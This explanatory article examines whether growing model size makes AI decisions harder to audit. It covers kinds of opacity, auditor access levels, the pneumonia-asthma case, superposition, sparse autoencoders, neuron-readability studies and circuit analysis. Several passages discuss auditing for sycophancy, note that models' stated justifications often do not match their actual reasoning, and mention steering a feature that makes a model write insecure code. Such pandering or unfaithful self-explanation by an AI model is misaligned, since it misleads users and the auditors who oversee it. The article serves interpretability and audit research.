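# Model scale, opacity and the human ability to audit AI decisions

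## What auditing an AI decision requires and what makes a system opaque

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a check, by someone other than the system, of a single decision, the system's general behaviour or its internal workings. Banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to score applicants and patients, and the people who answer for those scores often need to know how the system produced them. Modern neural networks are frequently opaque, meaning that a person responsible for the system cannot find out why it produced an output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its outputs. The word also refers to research that tries to increase it.

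An AI system can be opaque for several different reasons, most of which have nothing to do with its size. This is partly why researchers dispute the common view that the larger a network is, the harder its decisions are to explain.

### Neural networks and how large they have become

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) compares parameters to knobs. A model's size usually means its number of parameters.

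Training typically starts with random parameter values. The training program feeds in an example, such as the opening words of a sentence if the task is to predict the next word, and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, moves all of them a little in the helpful direction, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. No engineer picks the final values. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that generative AI systems "are grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function.

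Most language models also have attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head computes how relevant each earlier word is and brings in information from those words in proportion to their relevance. One head might connect a pronoun to the noun it stands for. A layer has many heads working in parallel, each with its own parameters.

Model size has grown steeply but unevenly. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters in December 2021 and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022, according to the reference table *List of large language models*. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which came between the two, had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on far more text. Other developers then also trained smaller models on more data, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, published before GPT-5 came out. The largest models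 now have trillions of parameters. In 2025, Meta described a Llama 4 model with about 2 trillion, of which 288 billion are active at any one time.

Outsiders do not know the parameter counts of many leading models. OpenAI first withheld this figure for GPT-4, in 2023. Where a developer publishes no details, the research institute Epoch AI estimates the computation used in training from the model's scores on standard tests. The lowest confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on Epoch's database of over 3,700 models. Outsiders therefore often lack the reliable size figures they would need to determine whether opacity rises with size among the most capable models.

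The parameter count is a rough guide to how hard a model is to understand. Nobody audits a network by reading its parameters one by one, which would take about 32,000 years for a trillion parameters at one per second. Auditing depends on whether the parameters group into parts that a person can name and follow.

### One decision, many decisions, or the machinery

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess mortgage applications and rejects one. To audit the decision, an auditor needs the exact input, the version of the model that processed it, the output, and an account of what in the input drove the result. The account is the hard part because it must describe what the model actually computed, not just sound plausible. Asking the model is not enough, because language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024)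 point out from earlier experiments in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as an example of a field where opacity keeps AI out because the law requires explanations.

An audit of behaviour over many cases measures how often the bank's model errs, and for which applicants. It requires a large sample of applications that resembles those the bank will receive, plus some record of the right answers. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias in roughly this way. The auditor does not have to look inside the model, but the conclusion applies only to the sample, and a model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its computation is still biased.

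To audit a model's internal workings, an auditor needs its parameters, its activations (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input) and a method for turning both into statements a person can check, such as "this part of the network responds to the applicant's postcode". This evidence could in principle cover applications that nobody has yet submitted, but it is the hardest kind to obtain. The debate about model size is mostly about whether anyone can obtain it for a large model.

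Succeeding at one of these does little to help with the others. The bank may know its model's error rate precisely and still not know why the model refused this applicant.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

The sociological literature had classified the reasons for opacity before large language models existed. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three reasons, which the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) renamed intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity.

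Intentional opacity occurs when a company or a state hides how its system works, to protect a trade secret or to avoid scrutiny. Disclosure removes it. Illiterate opacity comes from a lack of technical training. Most people cannot read code or equations, so they cannot understand the system even if its owner publishes everything. Education or hiring an expert helps.

Intrinsic opacity means that even an expert with access to every file can be unable to explain why a model produced a given output. Machine learning fits a function over a very large number of dimensions at once, while people reason with a handful of factors that have names and meanings. A loan officer weighs income, debts and repayment history, whereas a network may combine thousands of quantities that ordinary words don't describe, each of which matters only in combination with the rest. The network may also store several concepts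 in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Only this mismatch could result from size itself. A firm can hide a ten-number formula as easily as a trillion-parameter network, and a reader without mathematical training cannot follow either. Publishing the trillion weights would end the secrecy but not the mismatch, which the developer's own engineers also face. Amodei concedes that when a system summarises a financial document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. He had some reason to emphasise this gap, because he was arguing for more interpretability research, in which Anthropic has a commercial interest, but it is still a notable admission from a developer about its own products.

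Greater size does not necessarily deepen the mismatch. A larger network has more numbers to follow, but it also has more room to represent its concepts separately.

### How much an auditor may see

Secrecy comes in degrees, and Casper and colleagues set out a vocabulary for them, adapted in part from software testing.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit inputs and see outputs | Test sets, hand-written attempts to provoke failures |
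| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Searches for failures that use those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Can run any analysis on the model, but cannot copy its parameters | Study of internal mechanisms, further training, searches guided by gradients |
| White-box | Full access to parameters and activations | All of the above, without the restriction on copying |
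| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a choice the developer made |

A gradient, in the table, shows how the output would change if each input number changed slightly. An auditor can use it to search for inputs that make the system fail instead of guessing at them. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels because an auditor could have the training data without the model, or the model without the training data.

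The main argument against relying on outputs alone is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, establish that there is none. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to pander to its user. An auditor may want to know whether a model answers differently once a user has said that he is conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for slanted answers. Access to the internals lets the auditor train a small classifier on the model's activations and see whether it can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. That is better evidence than any number of transcripts without slanted answers, though a classifier can also fail because it is too crude.

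*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, treats output-only testing as the minimum needed for any informative audit. It lists two advantages of such testing, which are that it works on any model, whatever its design, and that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open which situations call for more. Its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who accept querying models as part of an audit but object to audits that end there. Up to January 2024, the known external audits of leading proprietary systems had largely relied on querying alone.

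Developers worry that wider access will leak their models. To reduce that risk, auditors could work through a controlled interface or in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. But these arrangements only address secrecy. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the parameters, but whether the auditor can understand them depends on how intrinsically opaque the model is. Casper and colleagues themselves call the thorough analysis of large models an open challenge.

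### The pneumonia model

A medical case from the 1990s shows that reading a model can reveal things that testing it does not. A large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The project rejected neural networks even though they were the most accurate models it considered. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.

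The reason was a rule found in another, less accurate system whose rules people could read. According to the rule, patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that took the score as a reason to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that kept them alive.

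The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable. But they could not list the other patterns of the same type, because nobody could read the networks to find them. For example, pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe in the data.

In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and fitted a model that people can read. It computes the probability of death *p* as a sum of separate terms:

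log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, such as age together with cancer. A doctor can look at every curve as a graph. A term worth +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The asthma term was negative, as it had been twenty years earlier, and the simple repair was to delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. Nobody on the original project had noticed either effect, although they had readable models. A readable model makes such errors possible to find, but someone with medical knowledge still has to look for them.

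Testing the model on past data would not have exposed the problem. The researchers fitted it to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, but the asthmatics in the test group had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted low risk for them was correct. Correcting the asthma term could even lower the test score. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which needs to predict outcomes under the usual care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

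An auditor with only black-box access could have caught the asthma error by submitting the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. Each patient is described by only 46 facts, so it is feasible to test each one in turn, and even all 1,035 possible pairs. A language model has too many possible inputs to test this way, so the auditor has to guess in advance which ones to try.

Caruana and colleagues built the same type of readable model for a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. This model used 3,956 facts per patient and had 4,456 terms. Instead of reviewing all of them, they examined the six terms that had raised the risk most for each of three patients, which gave a sensible account of each case. The larger model was therefore much harder to audit in full, though its individual decisions remained fairly easy to explain. However,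 every one of those terms had a plain meaning, unlike the parameters of a neural network.

This leaves three questions. Does size by itself widen the mismatch between a network's computation and human reasoning, or can larger networks be at least as easy to read as small ones? How do training methods and competition between developers change what an auditor can inspect in a model of any size? Can people catch a very accurate system's rare and unexpected failures in time, and when is such a system still a better choice than a less accurate one whose faults are frequent and familiar?

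## Whether single neurons and features become harder to read as models grow

A single neuron is the simplest thing to examine for an auditor with full access to a network's parameters. The auditor runs many images or texts through the network, collects the ones that make the neuron produce a large output, and looks for what they have in common. If every neuron stood for one thing, such as a wheel or a floppy ear, a network with a hundred times as many neurons would take a hundred times as long to read but would be no harder to understand.

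In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that many neurons do not work like this. They studied InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, and found a neuron that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Whether this problem is worse in larger networks depends on its cause. In October 2026, Cammarata reopened the question of what causes it by arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the cat-and-car neuron.

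### How two neurons can store five features

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that represents one property of the input or output, such as "this is a dog". Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave the standard account of the hypothesis, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with five concepts stored in two neurons.

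The outputs of the two neurons define a point on a graph, with neuron A's output on the horizontal axis and neuron B's on the vertical axis. Two features can have one axis each, and because the axes are perpendicular, changing one feature doesn't change the other. Five features can each have an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with the arrows spaced 72 degrees apart. A neuron in the next layer detects a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow, which requires only the weighted sum that every neuron already computes.

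Suppose the input contains only a dog, so the point sits at the tip of the "dog" arrow. The point scores 1 along that arrow, cos 72° = 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, and cos 144° = −0.81 along the other two. If each detecting neuron subtracts 0.31 and turns negative results into zero, the four absent features come out at zero and "dog" comes out at 0.69, so two neurons have stored five features without a mistake.

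The scheme fails when two features occur together. Suppose the arrows for "dog" and "heart" are 144 degrees apart, with "apple" halfway between them. When both features are present, the point is the sum of their arrows, which lies exactly along "apple". It scores 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart", so after the subtraction the next layer wrongly detects an apple and misses the dog and the heart. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more of the five coincide in about one input in a thousand, which is rare enough for the scheme to work. At 20%, they coincide in about one input in four, and the scheme is useless. Superposition therefore needs features that are rarely active, as most specific concepts are.

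With more neurons, a model can represent more features with little interference between them. Only *m* directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of *m* neurons, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *m*. Two directions picked at random have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so for 4,000 neurons a typical overlap is about 0.016. If *k* other features are active, they disturb the reading of any one feature by roughly √(*k*/*m*). For 40 features and 4,000 neurons, that is 0.1, compared with a signal of 1.

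Neuron A has a non-zero output for all five features, so anyone who studies it alone will find it polysemantic. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause. Two neurons have enough room for two features, but both neurons will still be mixed if the features' arrows run diagonally to the axes. Mixed neurons therefore do not prove that a network has run out of space, and adding space may not remove them.

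### Two predictions about size

If a task has a limited number of features worth learning, a larger network has more neurons per feature, so it needs less overlap between features and could eventually give each one its own neuron. But if there are practically endless features, each rarer than the last, a larger network can keep adding them at least as fast as it gains neurons. Its neurons then still respond to a mix of features, and there are more neurons to read.

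Larger language models pick up rarer features. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes experiments by Huang and colleagues on models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In their account, a model with *N* neurons learns the *N* most useful features, ranked by how common and how important they are, and only sufficiently large models learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the training data. This supports the idea of an endless list of features, but it does not imply that larger models pack features more densely, because the number of features per neuron stays at one.

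A second result suggests that wider models have more room to represent tokens separately. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Liu, Liu and Gore of MIT examined the output layers of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These layers hold one direction for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The directions overlapped in every model, but the overlap shrank in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width in dimensions. On this account, the overlap would disappear once the width equalled the vocabulary size. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, while the models have a few thousand dimensions.

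The MIT result is less helpful to an auditor than it sounds. The measurement used a fixed vocabulary, so the number of features could not grow, but the number of concepts in a model can. The overlap between feature directions also determines how much features interfere with each other, not how easy each neuron is to read. If the directions are random relative to the neurons, every feature still involves every neuron, however wide the model is. The network would then work better without its neurons becoming easier to read.

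Olah has conjectured that as models become more capable, they first become harder to read and later easier. On this view, very simple models use simple concepts that people recognise, models of middling ability use muddled ones because they cannot yet form the right distinctions, and better models form crisp concepts much like our own. Once models surpass human ability, their concepts may become alien to us. The conjecture is about capability, which does not track parameter count closely. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a gloomier suggestion from Olah, that much of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

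### What researchers measured in 2023 and 2024

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find individual units (roughly, neurons) easier to understand in larger image models. One reason they gave for expecting this was that a larger model can devote more units to its features without superposition. They drew 84 units at random from each of nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that made a unit fire strongly and nine that made it fire weakly, then picked which of two new images would make it fire more. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

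When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% for all nine models. Neither model size nor training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made a useful difference. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With synthetic examples, which a program generates to make the unit fire as strongly as possible, scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

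The 80% overstates how readable the units are in all the models, because the two new images were the ones in the collection that activated the unit most and least. Scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images. The largest model was also only 13 times the size of the smallest, and the nine differed in design as well as size. Still, the result fits neither prediction well, since the extra neurons didn't make the units easier to read or make them unreadable.

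For language models, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) replaced the human participants with GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from passages of text marked with the neuron's outputs. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's output on each word of a text, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real outputs. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 (0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

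The technique worked poorly on larger models, possibly because neurons become harder to read as models grow. OpenAI suggested more narrowly that later layers may be harder to explain. The score also depends on the explainer's skill as well as the neuron. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and stronger explainers got higher scores from the same neurons. A low score could therefore mean that the neuron was polysemantic, that it represented a single concept with no name, or that GPT-4 had described it badly.

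Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and tried to undo the packing with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. From the activations *x* it computes a list of feature strengths *f*, and from *f* a copy x̂ of the original:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),  x̂ = *Vf* + *c*

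ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are the autoencoder's own parameters. The list *f* has many more entries than *x*. Training minimises

|*x* − x̂|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

so that the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Applied to the two neurons above, an ideal autoencoder would take in two numbers and return five, with only "dog" above zero when the input shows a dog. The auditor then reads the features and leaves the neurons aside.

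Anthropic had shown this on a model with one layer, and many doubted that it would work on a large one. In May 2024, Anthropic (2024) reported millions of high-quality features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then on sale. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes one feature for unsafe code. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude wrote code with a security hole, and when they suppressed it, Claude wrote harmless code. These interventions show that the feature influences what the model does, which a list of matching examples could not show.

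So the method worked despite the model's size, but it left a great deal out. The features came from one layer, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recalls that Anthropic conceded that mapping them did not explain all of the model's computations. An auditor who reads the copy x̂ also misses whatever it fails to reproduce.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

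A simple control experiment casts doubt on many of these scores. Researchers took a transformer, the design behind most language models, and left its parameters at their random starting values, so it had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and scored the features' readability with the usual measures. The scores could be similar to those from a trained model.

A network with random weights still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday". The description "fires on Tuesday" is correct and predicts very well when the feature fires. The structure comes from the text, and the random layers largely preserve it. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score over thousands of features mixes these with the trivial ones.

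Comparisons of model sizes by such averages should therefore use the difference between each model's score and that of a random network of the same size. Otherwise, a larger model's score could stay steady because its simplest features remain easy to describe, while the computations that matter most to an auditor become harder to understand.

### Cammarata's rereading

Most of the field had by then moved from neurons to features. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this shift was a mistake he helped cause. The interpretability startup Goodfire published the essay on 15 October 2026. Cammarata calls it informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

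He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. Looking again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times, he asked what single thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. The neuron also fires for fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's muzzle and a snail's shell do not activate it. These extra cases provide most of the support for his explanation, because anyone can invent a phrase that covers two pictures, but it is harder to find one that also sorts new pictures correctly. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature,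 which is a more modest claim than calling it only a V detector.

*Zoom In* also showed a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published candidate for this pattern.

He proposes what he calls recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. A neuron starts with a narrow job and extends it to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Under superposition the mixture really would be arbitrary, so an auditor who knew one of the neuron's meanings could infer nothing about the others. Under recursive generalisation,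 each step has a reason that a researcher can find by following the neuron through training.

The essay's best evidence on size comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to the researchers. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, and now finds 99–100% of that layer easily readable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Limited capacity made the concepts coarser without mixing unrelated ones. For example, small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

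This tests the effect of size more cleanly than Zimmermann and colleagues could, because they had to compare models of different designs. But their judges were strangers who saw 18 pictures, while Cammarata had spent thousands of hours on this network, so the results may differ because of who was looking. The same network also provides contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to identify curve detectors not found among the single neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. A V shape common to cats and cars does not account for those cases.

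Cammarata then turns to language models, whose neurons can have large negative outputs as well as large positive ones. He counts the two directions separately, as a neuron's two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

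He also claims that bigger models "learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize", in a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes. He adds that explaining one neuron limits what the neurons around it could mean. One of his examples is a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of someone whose bargain purchase has outperformed the expensive alternative. Thomas Fel, his colleague at Goodfire, is similarly betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel's training method relies on such representations but has so far run only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading systems.

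### From 1.7% to 90%

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing two figures. OpenAI's automated project, which Cammarata started in 2023, found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Three years later, he put the figure at 90%. The two figures measure different things, and a recheck of the older model, reported by Hindustan Times, helps separate the causes of the gap.

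| Work | Model | Unit | Standard | Share readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's description predicts the outputs (most generous threshold) | 1.7% |
| Cammarata's recheck, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons at random | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata's audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

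The neurons of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, and a sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard. The 20-point gap between GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and a model some twenty times larger may partly reflect a real benefit of size or newer design, but the unit being counted also changed. A neuron that does one job when its output is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative counts as mixed in the second row and as two clean poles in the third.

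Whether a neuron counts as responding to one thing also depends on how weak a response the auditor considers and how closely related two things must be to count as one. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump also fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people around him. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% figure as a rough pointer, which he included because early readers wanted a number.

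Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too low. He said several of its examples still look polysemantic to him and that it is "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has an obvious interest in the optimistic answer.

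### Tests that do not rely on a reader's judgement

Potts's objection has less force now that the technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has come out, on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, took measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, rather than asking whether a neuron "means one thing". They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every run. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions on ordinary text depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe best.

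They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, replacing a neuron's outputs with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had one role or one that clearly dominated, though the paper reports that some are polysemantic.

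Random text is an easy comparison because a random passage is rarely about anything close to a neuron's subject, so even a vague description can score well. The scores in Zimmermann and colleagues' study fell sharply on harder images, which is a reason for caution. The test on weak activations could miss rare behaviours because it averages over ordinary text. A behaviour that appears once in a million passages would barely change the average, even if it depended entirely on the activations the researchers had removed.

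Outside Goodfire, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", though its inputs alone make it look like a mix of unrelated concepts. Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

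This is the strongest support so far for Cammarata's general view, because researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. The problem of random networks affects such tests less, since those networks have no abilities to damage. But neither paper compares the same design across many sizes, so the claim that bigger models are *easier* to read still rests mainly on the retrained InceptionV1 and Cammarata's observations of language models.

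### Readable neurons in an unreadable model

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and he objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can name, while Hilton has in mind the workings of the whole model, for which a list of named neurons is only a start. Even the 2–4% that Cammarata leaves unexplained is a lot in absolute terms. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 40,000 to 80,000 of them would remain unexplained.

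Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models down completely into understandable components, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular misbehaviour.

Nanda's other objection is that neurons can act in combination. He suggests in Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects, which looks harmless, could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the problem it illustrates does grow with model size. To rule out such surprises, an auditor needs to know what neurons do jointly, in circuits, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons,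 and a model with ten times as many neurons has about a hundred times as many pairs.

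## Whether whole computations become harder to trace as models grow

A language model completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An auditor who had a correct label for every feature in the model would see active features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin. Two different computations fit that list. The model may have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas, then Austin as the capital of Texas. Or it may have produced "Austin" directly from "Dallas" because the two names often appear together, with the Texas feature active but playing no part. Similarly, a feature for the applicant's postcode can be active in a bank's model without contributing to the refusal.

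To find out whether whole computations become harder to follow as models grow, an auditor has to trace circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Labels for individual neurons are not enough, even if Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. If larger models need larger or messier circuits for the same job, their decisions will be harder to explain, however readable their neurons are.

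### How researchers find a circuit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes three steps in interpreting a network: splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. When researchers study circuits, the parts are usually attention heads and MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers.

The researcher first picks a narrow behaviour that can be scored. A common choice is to give the model "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" and measure how strongly it prefers "Anna" to "Tom". The researcher then removes one component and measures how far the score drops. The crudest way to remove a component is to set its output to zero. This can mislead, because the rest of the network may never have received a zero there and may break for that reason alone.

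Activation patching avoids some of this problem. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, in which Anna gives Tom the drink, saves one component's output, and inserts it into the run on the first sentence. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "Tom", that component carried information about who gave the drink. The researcher can also test a single connection by changing only what component A sends to component B. The researcher keeps the components and connections with large effects in the circuit and removes the rest. A program called ACDC automates this pruning.

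Removing components one at a time is known to miss components that back each other up. If two heads can each do the job, removing either one changes nothing, so the search discards both. To catch them, the researcher has to remove components in pairs, or in larger groups if there are more backups. A model with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. The table compares Pythia-160M, from a family of open research models, with Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads.

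| | Pythia-160M | Chinchilla | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 160 million | 70 billion | about 440 times |
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | 5,200 | 33 times |
| Pairs | 12,090 | 13.5 million | about 1,100 times |
| Triples | 620,620 | 23.4 billion | about 38,000 times |

Larger models have wider components as well as more of them, so the number of components grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The number of combinations of components soon exceeds both. Counting each MLP as one component also leaves out the thousands of neurons inside it.

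This arithmetic gives the worst case. Nobody tests all 23 billion triples, and a more efficient search is enough if a behaviour depends on a few dozen components that the search can find. Experiments must determine whether this holds in a large model.

### The Chinchilla study

Before 2023, the best-known circuits came from models such as the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger. They used multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with a letter. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, no better than guessing, while the full model scored 68%. The 7-billion version scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but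 could not turn an answer into a letter.

The researchers were able to find the relevant components. Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so they could calculate every component's direct contribution to the final answer without a separate run for each one. Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a different question, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for that other question.

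Working out what the components did was harder. The most interesting heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads search for something like "the third item in the list", and compressed the information behind the search to three dimensions without hurting performance. If the guess were right, the compressed version should have worked just as well with other labels, but with random letters in place of A, B, C and D, it recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads seem to use both an item's position in the list and something about those four particular letters.

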